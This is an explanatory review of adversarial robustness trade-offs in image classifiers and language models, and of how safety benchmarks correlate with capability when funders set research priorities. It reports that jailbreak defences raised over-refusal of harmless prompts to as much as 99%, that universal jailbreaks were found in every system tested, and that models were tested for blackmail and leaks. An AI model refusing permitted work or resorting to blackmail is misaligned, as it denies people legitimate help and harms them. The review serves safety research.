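Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss can be unavoidable. Their task has two classes, +1 and −1, with one strong feature that matches the class 95% of the time and d weak features. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of, say, 3/√d for class +1 and −3/√d for class −1. A single weak feature barely predicts the class, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

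An attacker who can shift every feature by 6/√d can make the weak features look as if they came from the other class. With 10,000 weak features, the shift is only 0.06. A classifier that relies on them drops from 99.9% to 0.1% accuracy, while one that relies on the strong feature stays at 95%.

In this setting, no classifier can be highly accurate both with and without an attack. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate without one. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier must get at least four fifths of those right by following the weak features instead. But an attacker can make any case in which the strong feature is right look exactly like one of these. The classifier will then be right at most a fifth of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

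Tsipras and colleagues built the conflict into this task, so their proof does not show that it exists in real images, but their experiments suggest that it often does. When they had few training images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered images acted as extra data. With full training sets, it lowered accuracy, and training against stronger attacks lowered it further.

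*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the error under attack into images the model gets wrong even without an attack and images it gets right but an allowed attack can make it get wrong. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt trained networks on CIFAR-10. With plain adversarial training, accuracy was 85.1% on unaltered images and 51.6% under a strong set of attacks. The error under attack was thus 48.4%, of which 14.9 points were errors on unaltered images and 33.5 points were errors caused by the attacks.

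TRADES, the method proposed in the 2019 paper, gives each part its own term in the loss:

loss = error on x + β × (difference between the predictions for x and for x + δ)

Raising β makes a model more robust but less accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version of adversarial training that adds unlabelled images and uses an ordinary model's predictions as their labels.

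Later work has confirmed the trade-off but also reduced it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still reports that robustness methods often lower accuracy on familiar data, because they discourage shortcuts that work only on such data. But EV-AT, a new method from Sournac and colleagues, reached 88.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 55.4% under attack, better than plain adversarial training on both, so some of the earlier loss came from the training method. The trade-off may also help explain the correlation of −0.42 between accuracy and resistance to attacks across the image classifiers in *Safetywashing*.

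### Confidence and calibration

An image classifier's capability is largely its accuracy, so adversarial training changes capability even when size stays fixed. This complicates any comparison of calibration.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust models were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, even on unaltered images. Some of them were also trained on extra data that their counterparts lacked, so adversarial training was not the only difference.

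Being less confident when wrong is not the same as being better calibrated. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy is

gap = (share wrong × confidence when wrong) − (share right × doubt when right)

where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Suppose an ordinary model is right 95% of the time, with 80% confidence when wrong and 98% when right. Its gap is 0.05 × 0.80 − 0.95 × 0.02, or about +2 points. A robust model that is right 85% of the time, with 50% confidence when wrong and 75% when right, has a gap of 0.15 × 0.50 − 0.85 × 0.25, or about −14 points. It is much less overconfident in its mistakes but much worse calibrated.

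Grabinski and colleagues accept that robust models are not always better calibrated on unaltered images. They report average calibration errors on CIFAR-10 of 0.67 for ordinary models and 0.19 for robust ones. Robust models appear better calibrated by these figures, but 0.67 is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of calibration error, because a model that is right 91% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 9 points on average. Their finding on confidence in wrong answers is more reliable.

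Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, ranked test images by how much an attacker had to change them to flip an ordinary model's answer. The model was generally most overconfident on the images that were easiest to flip, although the most fragile ImageNet images were an exception. This correlation is across images within one model, so it does not show that making the model more robust would improve its calibration.

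A form of adversarial training that teaches lower confidence on attacked images reduced calibration error only from 2.49% to 2.37% on CIFAR-10, and raised it from 6.11% to 7.95% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's raw scores by a single fitted number, cut the errors to 0.80% and 4.26% without changing accuracy. A developer who only wants better calibration can therefore get better results with less compute by using temperature scaling.

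Results for attacked images depend on the attack and on the length of training. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust models' confidence helped identify mistakes caused by the kind of attack used in training, while ordinary models were often more confident when wrong than when right. Against an unfamiliar attack that alters images at random, ordinary models' confidence identified mistakes about as well as robust models' did. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that adversarial training improved calibration on unaltered images, but calibration error on attacked images rose rapidly as training continued.

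Poor calibration can even make a model seem robust when it isn't. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that some adversarially trained text classifiers seemed robust only because their confidence was extreme. Simple temperature scaling made the overconfident ones much easier to attack. A researcher who finds a conflict between robustness and calibration should therefore first check that the robustness is real.

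### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Sournac and colleagues studied classifiers that may decline to answer when they are unsure. They kept the architecture, data and training budget the same and varied only the method of adversarial training. Their main measure of uncertainty, AUGRC, has a simple meaning: draw two test images at random, and it is the chance that the model gets the first one wrong and is more confident about it than about the second. Lower is better. If e is the error rate and A is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, then

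AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − A)

The measure depends on both accuracy and how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, much as the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration. Solving for A separates the two. The figures are for CIFAR-10 with the simplest image augmentation, averaged over three training runs. IKL-AT is a method from 2024.

| Images | Method | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC (%) | Implied A |
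|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Plain adversarial training | 85.1 | 2.79 | 0.87 |
| Unaltered | IKL-AT | 85.0 | 3.48 | 0.81 |
| Unaltered | EV-AT | 88.2 | 2.20 | 0.86 |
| Attacked | Plain adversarial training | 51.6 | 12.32 | 0.98 |
| Attacked | IKL-AT | 56.2 | 11.27 | 0.93 |
| Attacked | EV-AT | 55.4 | 10.70 | 0.97 |

Plain adversarial training and IKL-AT have almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, so their AUGRC scores there are directly comparable, and IKL-AT's is worse. Under attack, IKL-AT has the better score, but only because it makes fewer mistakes. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than plain adversarial training's does. This supports Sournac and colleagues' conclusion that gains in robustness do not reliably improve a model's uncertainty estimates. EV-AT and plain adversarial training have nearly equal values of A, which suggests that EV-AT's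 advantage comes mostly from accuracy.

*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models that outline objects in pictures. Adversarial training matched or improved accuracy on the models' most certain predictions. But this accuracy also rises when a model makes fewer mistakes overall, so the comparison has the same weakness.

The benchmark by Sournac and colleagues has no ordinarily trained network, so it cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training. A better design would use three networks of one architecture: a robust network, a fully trained ordinary network, and an ordinary network stopped early, when its accuracy on unaltered images matches the robust network's. Comparing the robust network with the fully trained ordinary one gives the total effect on calibration, and comparing it with the early-stopped one estimates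 the direct effect. Stopping early may itself affect confidence, so a further comparison should match accuracy by training an ordinary network on fewer images.

### Gradients and features that people can recognise

Adversarial training most clearly benefits image models by making it easier to see what they respond to. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's output. For ordinary networks the map often looks like noise, but Tsipras and colleagues found that for adversarially trained networks it follows the outlines and other visible features of the object.

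Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50. For each network, they altered one picture until the network's internal representation of it matched that of a second, target picture. The altered picture often still looked like the original when they used the ordinary network, but came to resemble the target when they used the robust one. The robust network gave the same result for kinds of object that were absent from its training data.

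Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why the two properties should go together. Take a linear classifier that labels an image x by the sign of x·z, where z is a fixed set of weights and also the saliency map. The smallest change that flips the label has length

|x·z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos(angle between x and z)|

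An image of length 5 is 5 units from the boundary if the image and the saliency map point in the same direction, but 3 units away if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A more robust model has a saliency map that looks more like the image.

For neural networks, the relation is only approximate. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with different penalties on large gradients, which is another way to make a network robust. Similarity between map and image rose with robustness on ImageNet but levelled off on handwritten digits. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of interpretability, because highlighting an empty area does not increase it, even when the absence of a line there matters.

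These gains are good evidence of a synergy because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so higher accuracy cannot explain them. Later work has broadly confirmed them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that adversarial training often produces sharper and sparser gradients. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), networks made robust by limiting how fast their output can change also gave explanations closer to human attention. The benefit therefore seems to come from robustness rather than from one particular training method.

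Clearer gradients also have drawbacks. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a stable map can still highlight a misleading part of the image. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a privacy risk for people in the training photographs. Gradients with recognisable structure can help researchers inspect a model, but they also help attackers reconstruct images like those in the training data.

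### New tasks and other shifts

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) tested robust and ordinary networks trained on ImageNet on 12 other classification tasks, on object detection and on outlining objects. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones despite lower ImageNet accuracy. Using ImageNet accuracy as the capability score would therefore underrate the robust networks, and matching networks on that score would not match them on general usefulness.

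Robustness itself can also carry over to new tasks. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), networks that started from a robust ImageNet model were more accurate on unaltered images than networks adversarially trained from scratch on the new task. They were usually less robust, but did better on every measure when training images were very scarce. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a family of simplified classification tasks, adversarial pretraining can give a deep enough model the best possible robustness on unseen tasks, while ordinary pretraining cannot, even with unlimited data.

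Robustness transfers more easily to a new task than to a new kind of disturbance. The losses on Taori and colleagues' video frames are one example. In another, Grabinski and colleagues found that ordinary models matched or beat robust ones against the unfamiliar random attack.

In the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images followed accuracy on unaltered images more closely than it followed accuracy under attack. For example, with one kind of augmentation, a method called TRADES-EMFF scored 88.9% on unaltered images, 81.4% on corrupted images and 51.2% under attack. IKL-AT scored higher under attack (55.9%) but lower on unaltered images (85.3%) and corrupted images (78.2%).

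### Language models

Latent adversarial training changes a language model's internal activations instead of its text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. An algorithm searches for a small change to the activations that pushes the model towards a harmful answer, and training then teaches the model to give the safe answer despite that change.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth et al., 2026) applied this method to Qwen3-8B. The standard version uses 4,947 harmful prompts paired with refusals, plus 165,297 harmless prompts to preserve the model's general ability. The paper's variant instead trains the model to disagree with only 66 statements describing bad traits, such as insulting people. This variant reduced the success rate of most jailbreaks to nearly zero, although the model saw no harmful requests during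 training.

Both methods increased over-refusal. The original model refused 53% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 66% after the personality training and 99% after standard latent adversarial training, with comparable rates of successful attacks after each. The personality training thus reduced the share of these prompts that the model answered from 47% to 34%, a loss of more than a quarter, although Merzouk and colleagues call the 66% refusal rate close to the original. Tests of general knowledge would not reveal this loss because their questions do not look harmful.

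Scores on MMLU and on school maths problems stayed close to the original model's, but the researchers stopped training when such scores began to fall. The result therefore shows that training can add some robustness without a measurable loss of general ability, but it doesn't show that more robustness would also come without a loss. How much ability the model kept also depended on the training data. Among versions of their method that cut successful attacks to 5% or less, the chosen one scored roughly 19% higher on a short version of MMLU than any other.

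The study is also a rare direct test of whether robustness makes a language model more truthful. Resistance to jailbreaks improved greatly, while TruthfulQA scores barely changed. Stopping when scores began to fall could have hidden a loss of truthfulness but not a gain, so the result is evidence against a strong synergy between the two. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not measure calibration.

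The harmless prompts a model refuses seem to depend on the attacks it trained against. In *CHASE* (2026), one model learned to resist attacks while another learned to find new ones. The first model still answered more than 60% of harmless prompts in the factual categories of one test, but it refused more than 70% of those that used figurative language, asked about fictional characters' privacy, or were set in games or stories. Attackers often disguise harmful requests in these ways, so the model had learned to refuse prompts that resembled them.

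Comparing finished models can miss this effect. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.03 between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. Even if the true correlation were zero, reducing one could still increase the other within each model.

Adversarial training doesn't always make a language model less useful. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained models to act for a user against an opponent trying to extract the user's information. Leakage by Qwen3-4B fell from 57.7% to 19.0%, while its task success rose from 52.5% to 59.5%. Two 8-billion-parameter models also leaked less, and their task success rose by 4.6 and 11.0 percentage points. The researchers tested the models on the same task they had trained them on, so some of the improvement may reflect practice. Meng and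 colleagues' work on other defences also suggests checking risks that the training did not target.

### Synergies, trade-offs and the role of attack strength

| Property | Effect of adversarial training | Type | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | Usually falls | Trade-off | Larger loss with stronger attacks; possible gain when training images are few |
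| Confidence in wrong answers on unaltered images | Falls | Synergy | Architecture also matters |
| Calibration on unaltered images | Mixed | Unsettled | Method and dataset; no comparison at equal accuracy |
| Calibration on attacked images | Mixed | Unsettled | Error grows with longer training; little benefit against unfamiliar attacks |
| Recognisable gradients and features | Improve | Synergy | Grows with robustness, then levels off on simple images |
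| Privacy of training images | Gets worse | Trade-off | Larger loss in more robust models |
| Transfer to new image tasks | Equal or better | Synergy | Robust starting models help most when new data are scarce |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | No reliable gain | Neither | Follows ordinary accuracy more than resistance to attacks |
| Answering harmless prompts (language models) | Usually gets worse | Trade-off | Kind of attack and training data |
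| Truthfulness (language models) | Little change | Neither | Tested only in small models |
| General ability (language models) | Holds, then falls | Depends on strength | Larger loss with longer training |

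## What the causal role of capability means for research priorities

A funder who wants language models to be more truthful could pay for work on truthfulness, pay for work on robustness in the hope that it also improves truthfulness, or wait for more capable models and spend the money on something else. The best choice depends on why truthfulness and robustness rise together.

### Working on problems that scale will not solve

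Ren and colleagues base their advice on the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount of it. If a good benchmark of some safety property correlates strongly with capability, more capable models will probably do better on it anyway. They therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist in larger models.

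They therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation, and preferably design it around a property that does not rise with capability. Developers should claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved by more than their gains in general capability would explain, and should recheck old benchmarks as training methods change.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds a reason for urgency. If AI systems come to do most AI research, there may be little computing power for safety work, and the paper argues against using it on goals that amount to making models smarter. It proposes leaving properties that improve with capability to capabilities researchers.

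But the authors also want training techniques that make safety properties rise with capability. A high correlation could therefore mean that greater capability solves a problem without safety work, or that a technique works and developers have to keep using it. A reader of the post similarly noted that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so the correlations may reflect developers' past practices. If so, a developer that stopped the safety work would lose the property, even with larger models. This is less of a concern for TruthfulQA, because its scores also rise with capability among base models.

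### Safety research that advances capability

The goal behind this advice is differential progress, which means improving safety relative to capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued for it in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which predates *Safetywashing*. They use "capabilities externality" to mean a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety work.

Suppose model A scores 60 on a safety test and 50 on a capability test. One research team produces model B, which scores 70 on safety and 50 on capability, and another produces model C, which scores 70 and 65. Both models gain 10 points on safety, but only B clearly reduces risk. C's extra capability may help it avoid accidents, but may also make it more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure effects on both safety and capability, and advise more cautious researchers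 to avoid methods that raise capability.

Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to give answers that users prefer partly trains it to be smarter. Ordinary image classifiers also get better at noticing unusual inputs, known as anomaly detection, as their accuracy rises, but some methods improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy. Targeted work on a safety property can therefore still be useful even when that property correlates strongly with capabilities.

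Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of other people are advancing capability, and that safety researchers can use the results. This is convincing as long as safety researchers get access to the models that others build.

Those other people also make the side effect less harmful. If they would have made the same advance a month later, the safety team has only brought its risks forward by a month. But any safety benefit that comes through capability would also have arrived a month later without the team, so the benefits that others would not have produced are mostly the ones that do not depend on capability.

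### Reasons not to wait for more capable models

A capabilities correlation describes the order of the models and says nothing about whether the best of them is safe enough. Suppose that five models, from least to most capable, resist 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of attacks. The correlation is 1, yet someone who tries ten independent attacks on the best model has a 65% chance that at least one will work. Hendrycks and Mazeika express reliability as a number of nines:

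nines = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the probability of success. The best of the five models has one nine, while a model that resists 99.99% of attacks has four. Models with four nines or more could show the same perfect correlation.

Most safety benchmarks do not help anyone decide how reliable a model needs to be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, while only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm. Anyone who plans to wait for scale to solve a safety problem needs a target score and an estimate of how fast the score rises. On the hypothetical truthfulness baseline used earlier, logit(p) = 0.2 + 0.3c, a model would need a capability score c of nearly 15 to reach 99%, whereas the strongest chat model in *Safetywashing* had a score of 4.85.

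A safety property can also reach an adequate level too late. In two years of tests summarised in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found that models first outperformed PhD-level experts on its biology questions in 2024. By the time of the report, it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Models therefore had dangerous knowledge before they had reliable safeguards. Ren and colleagues would not rely on scale to fix jailbreaks, but the same gap could open for a property that does improve with capability.

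Correlations from past models may not hold for future ones. Ren and colleagues note in their paper on the MASK honesty benchmark that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, but that still larger models reversed the trend. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks among their first 21 models, but 0.07 among the 19 they added later. With samples this small, the change could be due to chance.

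The reader who questioned the forum post also noted that if developers removed dangerous knowledge from their newest models, scores on WMDP would start to rise with capability. They also warned that a benchmark's creator could lower its capabilities correlation by testing more heavily safety-trained models. The author who replied suggested calculating correlations only among models trained with the same mix of techniques. This more modest view, that correlations are a starting point for predicting which problems will persist, is easier to defend than treating them as a ranking of research areas.

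### Benchmarks that correlate with nothing

A low capabilities correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues accept. Random numbers also have a correlation near 0. Selecting for low correlations can also favour measures that are easier to game. In R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' actions, the measure of recognising harmless records barely correlates with MMLU, but a model that labels everything safe would get a perfect score on it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the results on harmless and harmful records, would give the same model only 50%, and it has a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU.

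A high correlation with capability does not guarantee a benchmark's quality either. R-Judge's official metric, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

Averaging different tests can also produce a correlation near zero. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found almost no correlation between its own test of refusals and a safety score that averaged nine older tests. The older refusal tests correlated positively with the new one, but two content-moderation tests correlated negatively and cancelled out the positive correlations. A benchmark could likewise show little correlation with capability if it combined a property that improves with scale and one that gets worse.

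### The dispute over alignment theory

Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from broad risks to specific research problems, is a counterproductive guide for safety research. They object to long chains of verbal argument about how neural networks will behave. Their criticism does not extend to speculation that identifies possible failures, and they credit early theorists with the idea of corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction.

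For most of the areas they study, they list plausible arguments on both sides and then report the correlations. Similar arguments apply to AdvGLUE and to jailbreaks, for instance, but only AdvGLUE scores rise with capability. This is a good reason to measure correlations instead of guessing them.

The study is weaker evidence that theory leads researchers to the wrong problems. One of the paper's authors wrote the lists of arguments, and the study did not collect and score theorists' predictions. Many theorists worry about failures that would appear only in systems more capable than today's, and correlations among existing models can neither confirm nor rule out such failures. The authors concede part of this in a footnote to their forum post, where they say that a benchmark highly correlated with capability may fail to capture how the property could diverge from capability. Researchers also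 can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator using correlations alone, so anyone who uses correlations to set priorities needs some theory of how capability affects the property.

### A funding rule for each causal role

| Why the two properties rise together | What improving the first does to the second | What to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Capability improves both | Nothing | Each property for its own sake |
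| Developers train for both | Nothing | Continued work on each, since scale may help neither |
| The first raises capability, which improves the second | Improves it, along with capability | The first, if the benefits outweigh the risks of added capability |
| The first improves the second directly | Improves it at equal capability | Joint work |

If capability is a common cause of robustness and truthfulness, a funder should ignore any claim that robustness research will make models more truthful, though the research may still be worth funding for the attacks it prevents. Such claims deserve some suspicion anyway, since researchers applying for grants have an incentive to present capability work as safety work, as Ren and colleagues point out.

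If capability is a mediator, improving one safety property does improve the other, but it also brings the other effects of a more capable model. In the earlier example, raising robustness by one standard deviation raised capability by 0.6 standard deviations and truthfulness by 0.42. Suppose that each standard deviation of capability also raises knowledge of biological weapons by 0.88 standard deviations, in line with the correlation in *Safetywashing*. The same training would then raise that knowledge by 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.53 standard deviations. Whether the benefits outweigh this risk depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work, and how soon others would have reached the same capability.

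The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and several of his *Safetywashing* co-authors work, avoids such trades. According to its *AI Safety Research* page, it does not pursue research that improves safety by improving general capabilities. This rule is easy to apply, but it excludes projects whose benefits would outweigh the added risk. OpenAI, which says its best safety work came from its most capable models, would presumably accept more of these projects.

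A direct effect of one safety property on another justifies joint work in proportion to the effect's size. If a robustness project would also directly raise truthfulness by 0.2 standard deviations, and the same gain would cost $1 million through separate work, the project is worth up to $1 million more than its effect on robustness alone would justify. The best-supported example of a direct effect is that training models to follow an instruction hierarchy also made them more resistant to jailbreaks.

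Often nobody knows which role capability plays. In that case, a sensible default is to fund work on each safety property for its own sake, and to fund a small experiment on copies of one model before counting on improvements in one property to benefit another.

### The rule applied to four properties

Research priorities for truthfulness depend on whether models say false things out of ignorance or despite knowing better. More capable models make fewer mistakes out of ignorance, so a safety funder can mostly leave factual accuracy to developers, who have commercial reasons to improve it. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave similar advice in 2022, when they divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty and recommended working on the last two. The MASK results support this advice, since models trained with more compute were more accurate but no more honest. Robustness training looks like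 a poor way to improve truthfulness, since it hardly changed TruthfulQA scores in the one direct test described earlier.

Jailbreak resistance needs direct work. The UK AI Security Institute compared systems' robustness with their GPQA scores and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about 10% of the variance in robustness. The institute attributes most of the differences between systems to how much effort developers put into their defences. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and more than 7 hours in another released six months later.

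How much funders can expect greater capability to improve defences against attacks depends on whether it helps the defence as much as the attacker. Longer reasoning can help a model apply its safety rules, but a stronger model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Funders should ask for over-refusal results.

The right approach to calibration depends on how people will use a model's confidence. Temperature scaling is enough if they only need stated confidence to match average accuracy, without robustness research or a stronger model. If they need confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, rescaling won't help, but a more capable model might.

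On a very hard test, calibration error can fall as capability rises, even if the model gets no better at judging what it knows. A model that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 80 points if it gets 10% of the questions right, but only 50 points if it gets 40% right.

Sycophancy has the strongest claim to direct funding on the figures in *Safetywashing*, where more capable models were clearly more sycophantic. But *Safetywashing* also suggests that the trend may reverse, so a funder should first check whether it still holds. If capability causes sycophancy, each new generation of models will need more correction, whereas if developers' preference data cause it, better data might solve most of the problem. The correlation was almost the same among base models, which suggests that preference training is not the only cause. Direct work seems feasible, since the automated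 researchers described earlier reduced sycophancy. A funder should not expect this work to reduce weapons knowledge as well, even though capability made both worse in the same models.

### Adoption of capability-adjusted reporting

Hendrycks and Mazeika offered authors a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, to encourage them to report side effects on capability. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed sheet. Asked how the work improves safety more than capability, it answers that the work would speed up general abilities only in the way any comprehensive model of society might. That answer is reasonable for a conceptual paper, but it shows how easily authors can give a plausible claim instead of a measurement.

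In 2025 and 2026, several evaluators followed the recommendation to report how safety relates to capability. The MASK paper reports how accuracy and honesty each correlate with training compute, Sehwag and colleagues report how their safety scores correlate with a measure of general quality, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports a comparison with GPQA. None of the three adjusts a model's safety score for its capability.

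In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a public dashboard that ranks models separately on capability and risk. The risk index averages six tests, including MASK, resistance to jailbreaks, and overconfidence on very hard academic questions. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability indexes but ninth on risk. Claude Opus 4.5 came second on capability and had the best risk score, 33.6 out of 100, where lower is safer. Separate rankings make it harder to present a capability gain as a safety gain. However, they do not show how safe a model is relative to its capability, and the overconfidence test may partly reward capability for the reason given above.

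Wang and colleagues report partial correlations that control for capability, and recommend that others also adjust for it and state what their capability measure leaves out. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the results of Ren and colleagues to choose nine benchmarks that do not rise with capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of the nine barely correlated with one another, so benchmarks with a low capabilities correlation do not necessarily share some other safety trait. Even benchmark researchers do not yet routinely adjust for capability. Desai and colleagues, for example, leave removing the general factor to future work.

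There is less sign of change among developers. In 2024, Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting as a safety metric its results on BBQ questions whose answers are in the text, although those results track capability closely. Developers were still using BBQ accuracy as evidence about bias in 2026. Cost is a poor reason to leave out the comparison with capability, because Desai and colleagues have released the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A developer could use these scores to estimate the BBQ accuracy expected of a model with a given capability, and report that estimate beside the actual result.
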